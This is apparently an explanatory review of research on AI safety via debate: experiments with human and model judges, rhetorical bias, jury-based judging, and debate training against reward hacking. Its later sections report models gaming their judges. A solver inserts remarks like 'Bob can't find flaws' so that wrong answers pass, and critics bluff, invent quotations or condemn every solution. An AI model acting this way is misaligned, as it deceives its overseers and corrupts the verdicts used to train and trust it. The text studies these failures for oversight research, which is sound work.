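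Actual discussion added nothing to these gains. The 127 people mentioned above talked in small groups for three to ten minutes in a chat room, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Six moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. By Habermas's standards this was the best conversation in the study, because the participants were roughly equals, could question one another freely and were not told to win. They also had no new evidence and very little time, so the result is better evidence about brief chats than about deliberation in general. In the other group, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

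Language models on a panel can agree by following the majority instead of the reasons. Researchers told some models to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time during discussion, while those given the false belief adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, where the first group abandoned the correct answer 11.1% of the time and the second adopted it 27.8% of the time. Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

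### What the successful experiments shared

The next table compares the experiments with human judges. Figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Experiment | Task | Debaters | Judges | Comparison | Debate | Comparison result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Stories, open for 90 seconds | Paid writers | 194 online workers | Same evidence, no arguments | 71.7 (about half the questions) | 73.3 |
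| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Stories, open for five minutes | Paid writers | 16 selected freelancers | Same evidence, no arguments | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | Skilled people | The same 19 people | Consultancy | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 | People from the same group | Consultancy | 78 | 80 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | 68 adults, half of them sceptics | Consultancy | 70.1 (from 63.2) | 60.0 (from 61.4) |
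| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 laypeople, and 80 others for consultancy | Consultancy | 57.6 (from 41.3) | 48.8 (from 51.3) |

Judges were most accurate when the debaters had evidence that the judges lacked and could prove it was genuine. Michael and colleagues' judges nearly always began close to 50–50 and reached 84% accuracy, not far below the 92.5% that the researchers thought possible given some flawed questions. Judges in Khan and colleagues' trial reached 88% with the same kind of set-up. Carro and colleagues' participants, who faced a much stronger debater but had nothing to check its claims against, were the least accurate. The lack of verifiable evidence is only one possible reason, because the false statements in that experiment were unusually well matched to people's misconceptions.

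Debate can also help more when judges have more room to improve, though that doesn't guarantee they will. The judges in the 2022 experiments were already right about three times in four without arguments, which left less for a debater to add. Carro and colleagues' participants had the most room to improve, but improved only part of the way.

The effect of debater skill is harder to isolate. Skilled people beat GPT-4 as debaters in the one direct comparison, but not reliably, and the capable writers who served as debaters in 2022 did not help their judges. A good debater seems to be useful mainly when they can find something the judge can't.

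Adding a second turn did not help judges in a 2022 study, but in Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. More turns might have helped those judges, but we would need to know what share of correct verdicts also came after one round to tell whether stopping early caused the mistakes.

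### Learning a fact or following a reason

A judge can become more accurate by learning a fact or by seeing why one argument is better than another. Suppose the patient is a seventy-year-old woman, and her second doctor tells her that the trial behind the first doctor's advice enrolled only men under forty. If she works out for herself why that weakens the advice, she has judged an argument. If she changes her mind only because she heard a number that favours the second doctor, she has gained information that a good search engine might also have given her.

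Debate can restore a discourse between equals only if the judge follows the better reasoning. Experiments in which debaters know more than the judge can't establish this, because debaters can help by supplying facts the judge lacks. In the two experiments of 2022, judges had the evidence with or without the arguments, and the arguments made no measurable difference. Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their participants, but the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, so debaters could still help by supplying it.

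Their results with model judges support the same conclusion. These models probably knew many of the facts from training. When not told to hold a particular belief, the stronger ones were right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything. Among them, only GPT-5.2 reliably improved with debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when they have to revise a belief. Models differ from people in other ways, so this doesn't explain the human gains by itself.

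In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had already tried to separate the two kinds of help, using only models as judges. They drew 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three of these, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge and debaters had the same material, so a stronger debater's only advantage over the judge was its greater ability.

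Debate beat consultancy throughout but did not reliably beat a judge answering alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although giving the judge the article helped more. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly compared with answering alone and did not reliably help Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, perhaps because it was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, also did worse. Cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but the trend was weaker than Khan and colleagues found.

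The gap between debate and consultancy arises partly because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges then tended to follow a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones, which can offset some of the benefit when the model is usually right.

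*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the clearest sign that a weaker judge can use a stronger critic's reasoning. One model wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed answer and labeled the answer right or wrong. Neither the first model nor the critic had to argue for a position it rejected, so this format is closer to sincere discussion than an assigned debate is.

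The researchers scored judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five debater-judge pairs and had no measurable effect on the other two. Judges improved mostly at recognising wrong answers. On the coding problems, a second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic, so the improvement did not come just from hearing more.

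In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which the program would fail, and the judge would work through the program with that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge stopped checking once it had a critic. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancies but in only 31% of those after debates, when it instead summarised the disagreement as if the two speakers were witnesses.

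Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening objection, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges therefore needed one good reason that they could test, and programs and logic puzzles suit this kind of testing unusually well. Elasky and colleagues used no human judges. The closest human comparison is the judges of 2022, who also had the evidence in front of them and an argument for each answer, but the arguments did not help them.

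## Whether human judges reward rhetoric

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments with people could show whether judges respond to a debater's reasons or to the way the debater presents them. They also argued that debate might do harm if judges respond to the presentation.

Debate rests on the hypothesis that if both debaters argue as convincingly as they can, the result will be true and useful answers. Whether this holds depends on the judge. An honest debater can help a judge who is biased but willing to adjust once the bias is pointed out, or one who can check facts but is unsure where to look. But if the judge welcomes anything that reinforces her bias and refuses to hear that her sources are bad, the best way to win may be to feed the bias.

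Irving and Askell thought of debate as an amplifier that improves the verdicts of strong judges and worsens those of weak ones. They suspected that it works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, though they called this an intuition. Debaters could mislead judges without intending to. A system that learns from human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer, and it would pick up a misleading style if that style won debates.

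Seven years later, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) still called the psychology of the human judgements used in AI training "strikingly under-examined".

Rhetoric here means features of presentation that influence a judge without bearing on whether the claim is true. Every argument has some length, order and vocabulary, and the worry is that these could change the verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

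### Detective stories with two accusers

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether human judges reward rhetoric, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had been most inclined to blame. The judges had not read the story. Each debater first described the case using facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, and finally rebutted the other's. The debaters were told not to invent anything.

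The researchers began with a plain version of each debate. They then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in a style that targeted a known bias. There were four styles:

- anchoring, after the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first;
- fallacy oversight, after the tendency to miss faulty reasoning;
- pro-jargon, after the tendency to trust technical-sounding language;
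- verbosity, after the tendency to prefer longer answers.

The researchers used each style to argue for the true accusation in half of its debates and for the false one in the other half, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of the truth. They wrote two versions of every combination, which made 64 debates, and added four plain debates for a total of 68.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit. The researchers dropped those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369.

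The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Call the first speaker A and the second B. The shift is defined as

Δ = ½ [P(A wins when A has the style) − P(A wins when B has the style)]

Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker had the style, and 50% of the time when the second speaker had it. Switching which speaker had the style therefore changed about one verdict in six. Half of that 17-point gap is about 8.5 points, which agrees with the estimate.

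None of the four styles had a statistically reliable effect on its own. The estimates ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and the interval for verbosity was −0.8 to 22.3. The researchers found no evidence that the effects differed from one another. Verbosity is also the least purely rhetorical of the four, because the longer versions added a supporting reason, and judges may have been responding to that reason rather than to the style.

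Because the styles helped true and false accusations equally often, they did not favour falsehood overall. They could still help a liar whose honest opponent doesn't use them. That would lower *r*, the chance that an attack on a false answer succeeds, and raise *f*, the chance that a bogus attack on a true answer succeeds.

### An opponent who could not respond

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore rebutting the plain version of an argument that the judge saw only in rewritten form, so the opponent could not point out the style to the judge or adopt one of its own.

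Irving and Askell list "pointing out biases which might mislead the judge" among the arguments a debater may make. In a live debate, an opponent could therefore tell the judge that a technical phrase has a simple meaning and proves nothing. The experiment measured how susceptible judges were when no opponent could do this. The paper's title claims more, because it calls the protocol compromised even though the protocol includes an opponent who can reply.

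However, a live opponent might not remove the effect, because its objection has to persuade the same judge who found the style convincing. A liar can also falsely call an honest opponent's careful explanation padding or jargon. In the debate about Tangier described earlier, the honest debater correctly objected that a quotation belonged to another character, and the judge still sided with the liar. When turns are short, criticizing the opponent's style also leaves less room to discuss the evidence.

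The opponent could instead answer in kind. Liu and colleagues modelled the verdicts with a logistic regression:

log-odds that A wins = α + βX

Here *X* is 1 if A has the style, −1 if B has it, and 0 if neither does. If both sides used a style and each shifted the verdict equally in its own favor, the effects would cancel, and the judge would decide as though both had argued plainly. But no debate in the experiment had a style on both sides. Two long, jargon-filled arguments could easily hide the evidence better than two plain ones. The cancellation also assumes that a style helps a false case no more than a true one, but an honest debater with clear evidence may gain less from it.

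Neither debater could safely give up the rhetorical style first, because the game is zero-sum. Even if the truth won as often as before, both debaters would be exploiting the judge's weaknesses as well as giving her reasons, which is strategic action in Habermas's sense.

The researchers also selected the debates before showing them to people. They showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the style and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. So the 8.6 points measure the effect of examples that had already worked on at least one model, not how much jargon or length sways people in ordinary writing.

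This selection is less of a problem if the experiment is used as a guide to what trained debaters might do, because training on verdicts also keeps whatever wins. If the verdicts come from people, training will keep what works on people, and over many more attempts a debater might find more effective styles than those in the experiment. Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think that debate training by default leads players to exploit a model judge unless the rules restrict them.

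However, Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for their predicted effect on a judge, and their human judges were right 88% of the time. Those judges could see which quotations were genuine. Selecting for persuasiveness seems less dangerous when the debaters can prove what is in the evidence.

### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order made a bigger difference than any style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the time even when it was not telling the truth. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than chance.

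One explanation is that the judge knows nothing about the case when the first speaker describes it, so she hears everything afterwards as an addition to that account. Another is that the culprits may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the true side spoke first. The true side spoke second in the other two, and the researchers never reversed the order within a story. With only four stories, the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from differences between the stories, however small the *p*-value. The researchers could separate the two by running every story in both orders.

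The small number of stories also limits the main result. Each style appeared on both sides of every story, so differences between stories cannot explain the 8.6-point shift, though they might explain the order effect. But the statistical test treats the 369 verdicts as independent. The shift might also be larger or smaller with other stories, or in a subject such as medicine.

Debate's designers suggested holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the verdict depended on the order, judges who heard one order would disagree with those who heard the other, but this wouldn't show which verdict is correct.

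### Noticing the style and looking at the evidence

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the debate and which side had shown it. The 88 who correctly identified the side with the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 33 could name the style. They chose the side with the style 46% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

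Liu and colleagues suggest that people discount an argument once they recognise the bias in it. If so, a live opponent who pointed out the bias could help, since fewer than a third of the judges found the right side by themselves. But the judges answered questions about bias only after giving their verdicts, so that the questions would not put them on their guard. Someone who has just rejected an accusation has a reason to call the accuser biased, so the verdict may have led judges to report bias, rather than the reverse. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by warning a random half of the judges about bias before they read.

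Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. This difference is much larger than any of the styles made, which suggests that an opponent might help most by directing the judge back to the evidence. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that a model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

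However, nobody told these participants what to focus on. Careful readers may be more likely both to mention physical evidence and to get the answer right. Many readers would also do both if the physical evidence in a story clearly incriminated the culprit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the link may not be causal. They propose testing whether judges improve when required to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before choosing a winner.

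### When one advocate is better than the other

The debaters in these experiments were roughly equal in ability, as the argument for debate requires. Irving and Askell hoped that misleading behaviour would lose "as long as the two sides are reasonably well matched". Simulated trials give some idea of what happens when they are not, though the judges were language models.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each case, at least one of the real judges had dissented. Four language models of differing skill wrote arguments for both parties. The researchers then asked 20 model judges (some were the same model with different settings) for a total of 24,000 decisions, each based on the facts of a case and one argument for each side.

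The advocates were assigned to the parties at random, so an advocate that wins much more than half the time must be winning because of its arguments rather than the cases it drew. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the strongest won 63% to about 90% of the time.

A judge can be hard to persuade because it holds a considered view or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. To tell these two cases apart, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in some trials. In others, they presented a single argument against the answer the judge had given when it saw only the facts. The table shows results for four of the judges.

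| Model judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a single opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A judge that is hard to persuade does not necessarily judge well. GPT-5-nano appeared to be the judge least swayed by skilled advocates, but a single opposing argument usually changed its verdict, and the order of the arguments affected its verdict more often than not. It seems to have been equally persuaded by both arguments and to have picked between them almost at random. GPT-5.1 was about as hard to sway as Mistral when given both sides, but a lone opposing argument rarely changed its verdict.

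Three of these 20 judges significantly favoured whichever side came first and five favoured the second, so the order effect among Liu and colleagues' human judges may not carry over to models, or vice versa.

The cases also have no agreed right answer, so judges are not necessarily mistaken when they side with the stronger advocate. That advocate may have found a legal point that the other missed, which is what a court would want. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the stronger advocates won by finding good points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up. It narrowed the gap for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and not reliably for any of them.

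In a further test, two advocates each argued against themselves, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, again by small margins, so the content of the arguments mattered a little. Most of the stronger advocates' advantage came from how they argued the points, which could include clearer logic as well as smoother prose.

If skill alone decided debates, they would be useless for finding the truth. Suppose the stronger debater wins 90% of the time whichever side it argues, and is equally likely to argue the right or wrong side. The correct side then wins with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Using two copies of the same model is meant to prevent this, but does so only partly if a model argues more persuasively for what it already believes, as Carro and colleagues found in their earlier study.

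One result supports adding a second advocate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, changed its answer in 55% of cases when the conversation included its earlier answer and a user argued against it, but in only 11% when it saw the same argument without its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A judge who hears two advocates on opposite sides has no single user to agree with.

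None of this shows how easily people are persuaded. In *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, Suttle (2026) says nobody knows whether human judges would be swayed more or less than these models, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges.

### Steering towards a judge's blind spots

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the question. In a longer debate, the debaters can influence which question the judge decides, as Alice and Bob did when they narrowed their dispute about a photograph to one pixel. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) argued that this makes debate vulnerable whenever the judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards questions she tends to get wrong. Winning this way instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

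A judge might not repeat a random error on another day, but she repeats a systematic error whenever she faces the same kind of question. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates the two by treating the human as a function *H* that answers questions with some randomness, and the oversight method as a procedure *M* that can only put questions to *H*. The method is acceptable if the combination, *M*(*H*), is safe. *M* can overcome random noise by asking a question enough times. Repetition doesn't help when *H* is systematically wrong, so a safe method also has to work despite systematic errors.

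Suppose the patient with two doctors judges nine out of ten medical claims correctly and always gets the tenth kind wrong. If the dispute came down to a claim picked at random, she would be right 90% of the time. But a dishonest doctor who knows her weakness will try to make everything depend on a claim of the tenth kind. If an honest case rests on ten claims, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being a kind that she wrongly rejects, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

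1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An attacker who can find any true claim that the judge would wrongly reject, and can convince the judge that the whole case depends on it, has about a 65% chance of defeating a true case before a judge who is right about 90% of claims. The honest debater can also choose which claim to dispute, and needs only one claim in a false case that the judge can recognise as weak. So the rules about who chooses the point in dispute may matter as much as the judge's overall ability.

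A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, where the debaters argued for fixed statements. They note that in the worst case, debaters would instead look for any claim they can find that the judge will get wrong. They report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider this worst case crucial in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which calls urgently for solutions.

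### Three jurors instead of one

Voudouris proposes a partial remedy, debate by jury, in which several people judge the same debate. It works if the judges' errors are relatively uncorrelated, because a debater then has trouble finding a blind spot that most of them share.

By the voting formula given earlier, a majority of three jurors with independent errors is right 64.8% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time (0.216 for all three plus 0.432 for exactly two), but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. If the jurors always make the same mistakes, the majority is right exactly as often as a single juror.

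The calculation assumes that the question has a correct answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* identifies as the central philosophical commitment of such results. This assumption holds for a detective story but may not hold for an appeal that divided the judges.

Shared blind spots can make a jury worse than a single judge. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the other third, for an average of 60%, and that jurors' errors on any given question are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time on the first group and 10.4% on the second, or 63.2% overall, which is a modest improvement over a single judge. But if a debater can steer every dispute into the second group, a single judge will be right 20% of the time and the jury about half as often. Adding more jurors would push the jury's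 accuracy closer to zero.

The same thing happens with rhetoric that affects everyone alike. Suppose individual judges would split evenly, but a style raises one side's share of their verdicts to 58.6%, the shift that Liu and colleagues measured. With independent votes, that side would win about 63% of three-person juries and 72% of eleven-person juries, so the larger jury amplifies the shared bias. Carro and colleagues found a similar danger in panels of copies of one model. When they gave most of a panel the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did not help.

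Language models have particular trouble supplying independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges of whether answers are correct, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best single judge. The paper explains this with a formula. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

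(1/*K*) ε(1 − ε) [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

If three judges' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is a third of a single judge's. At a correlation of one half it is two-thirds, and at a correlation of one the extra judges don't reduce it at all. The best models shared most of their mistakes. Panels of less similar models might do better, but choosing them would require knowing in advance where each model goes wrong.

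People may differ from one another more than language models do, but the styles that Liu and colleagues tested target biases that many people share. A jury chosen for varied expertise would help when one member lacks knowledge, but perhaps not when most members prefer longer answers. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how diverse a jury should be, whether its members should talk before they vote, how much weight to give their confidence, and whether some of them could be machines.

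Training the jurors could help or hurt. Liu and colleagues recommend checklists like those researchers have proposed for courtroom judges, and say that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent with one another. This consistency is good if it comes from removing a mistake that some judges were making. But if a checklist only gave all the jurors the same habits, their errors would become more alike, and a debater who found a way around it could mislead the whole jury.

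## Whether training teaches good argument or judge hacking

In the experiments described so far, the debaters were not trained to win. Khan and colleagues made theirs more persuasive by having a model write 16 drafts and using the best one, but the verdicts did not change the model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training in which each verdict changes the debaters slightly and the changes build up over many debates. Researchers have now tried this, but with language models instead of people as judges.

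### Why training is a harder test

Suppose a debater has a trick that fools the judge but uses it in only one draft in 10,000. Choosing the best of 16 drafts will find it in about 0.16% of debates. Training, however, makes whatever won more likely to appear in later drafts. If each round doubled the trick's frequency, it would appear in about a tenth of drafts after ten rounds and in most after thirteen. The trick might also work on every question, whereas a sound argument about one question is often no use for the next.

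Good habits, such as quoting the passage that settles a dispute, can spread in the same way. Training over many steps therefore tests whether the better argument still wins after the debaters have had ample opportunity to find something that works better on the judge. Choosing among drafts gives only weak evidence about this. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses the method as a substitute for training that takes less compute, acknowledges that it cannot reveal tricks that work across questions.

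Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting mistakes in how it is awarded instead of by doing the task. When the reward is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small solver models on school arithmetic problems without a critic, rewarding them when a judge model accepted their answers as correct. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The solver got each of these numbers right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. In the worst case, the judge came to accept almost every answer while the solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

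### Early results on reading questions

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate stories that the judge couldn't see. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The researchers let the debate continue from each one, then trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted to imitate human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues.

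Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training also made a consultant more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested a format that was missing from the human trial. In it, the judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers without seeing each other's work. The model judge was right 75% of the time in this format, 77% in debates and 68% with a single consultant. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from hearing both cases. One-round debates, which leave no chance to reply, were as useful as two-round ones. Training taught these debaters to show more evidence, but there is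 little sign that it taught them to refute each other in ways that helped the judge.

The trained debaters did about as well with a different judge, an unadjusted GPT-4o, while the consultants did much worse. Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing. But tricks can also carry over between judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one judge learned to produce adversarial outputs that also fooled other strong model judges.

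### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more demanding test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) They used competition mathematics problems and hid nothing from the judge. Each debate went as follows:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes out a solution and a final answer.
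2. The critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads the solution and criticises it.
3. The judge, a smaller model, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Training updated the solver and critic but not the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon surpassed it. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

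A solver trained without a critic kept earning higher reward, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions before training was a third complete, and later in nearly all. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of the problems concerns a boss who puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile over the course of a day. The secretary always types the top letter and has finished letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The solver reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would come next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If *k* of the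 first seven letters remain, letter 9 has *k* + 1 possible places in the order, plus the case in which she has already typed it. The total is

Σ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 704, summing over *k* from 0 to 7

The solver padded its answer with comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted its wrong answer of 128. A critic could have exposed the mistake by asking what happens if letter 9 arrives late.

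With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Simple accuracy can make a failing judge look reliable. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 69 of those along with 28 of the 30 wrong ones. This judge is right 71% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.14.

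In one debate, the solver looked for the smallest possible value of an expression and relied on a number that no valid choice of variables could produce. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge dismissed the objection. The researchers chose these two debates as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the judge was this careful.

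### Where the 45% comes from

The table gives the solver's best accuracy on problems that it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Rewarding the solver with true answers instead of the judge's unaided verdicts was worth 4.7 points. Adding the critic was worth 2.1 points, or 45% of that gap:

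(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. The critic would have recovered 37% of the gap if another run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes them overconfident that debate was better.

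Two points is a small gain, but the comparison favors the solver without a critic. The researchers used the true answers to find when that solver performed best. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop and could easily train past the peak. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning might explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

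Simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up hacking, because the judge preferred one for reasons other than correctness. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But when Arcadia Alignment selected drafts on programming problems, adding a fixed critic stopped the decline in accuracy, and choosing the most damaging critiques brought no reliable further gain. A fixed critic may be enough against a solver that picks from a few drafts, but not against one that has many rounds to learn what the critic misses.

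### The critic had to keep it short

These results depended on a word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. All three limits worked about equally well. Liu and colleagues found hints that people also favour length.

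Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. The researchers usually instructed it to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It quibbled over the wording of problems, and with a 150-word limit it used bold text and emphatic language. A critic told simply to find the strongest evidence against the solution came to behave the same way. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it learned in training to ignore them and solve the problems. In Habermas's terms, the critic and the solver are both strategic speakers, whose honesty depends on whether it helps them win.

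This is a problem for the idea that a second debater restores the force of the better argument. The solver and critic were the same model and therefore equals, but that was not enough. The judge was not their equal, so when the critic could write as much as it liked, length swayed the judge more than reasoning did.

A defender could reply that a rule imposed from outside does not disqualify a debate, since courts limit the length of briefs and the time for oral argument, and Habermas came to accept legal procedure as a way to make up for the weaknesses of ordinary discussion. It is harder to know which rule to impose. The DeepMind researchers could see accuracy collapse because they had the answers. People supervising questions without known answers would have to choose a limit using questions that have them, and hope that it still worked. In the blog post, the researchers have people design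 the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol, while models give the verdicts.

The 150-word limit on critiques cuts explanation as well as padding. A critic may need more space to explain a subtle error to a judge that could not have found it alone, and the researchers acknowledge that their rule sometimes prevents this. The solution had no such limit. Restricting only the critic does not meet Habermas's requirement of an equal opportunity to contribute, though the solver does have more to explain.

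Letting the solver reply may help when the judge is weak. The researchers made the judge worse by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began bluffing, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge became more reliable, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge. But its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, letting the solver reply made no difference.

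In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although the same model learned fairly well when it only had to tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance *s* of finding a flaw was high, but the chance *j* that the judge would accept the point was hard to raise. The judge may have been too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

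### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge, but their results were less reassuring. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between what it reached with no critic and what it reached with rewards based on true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

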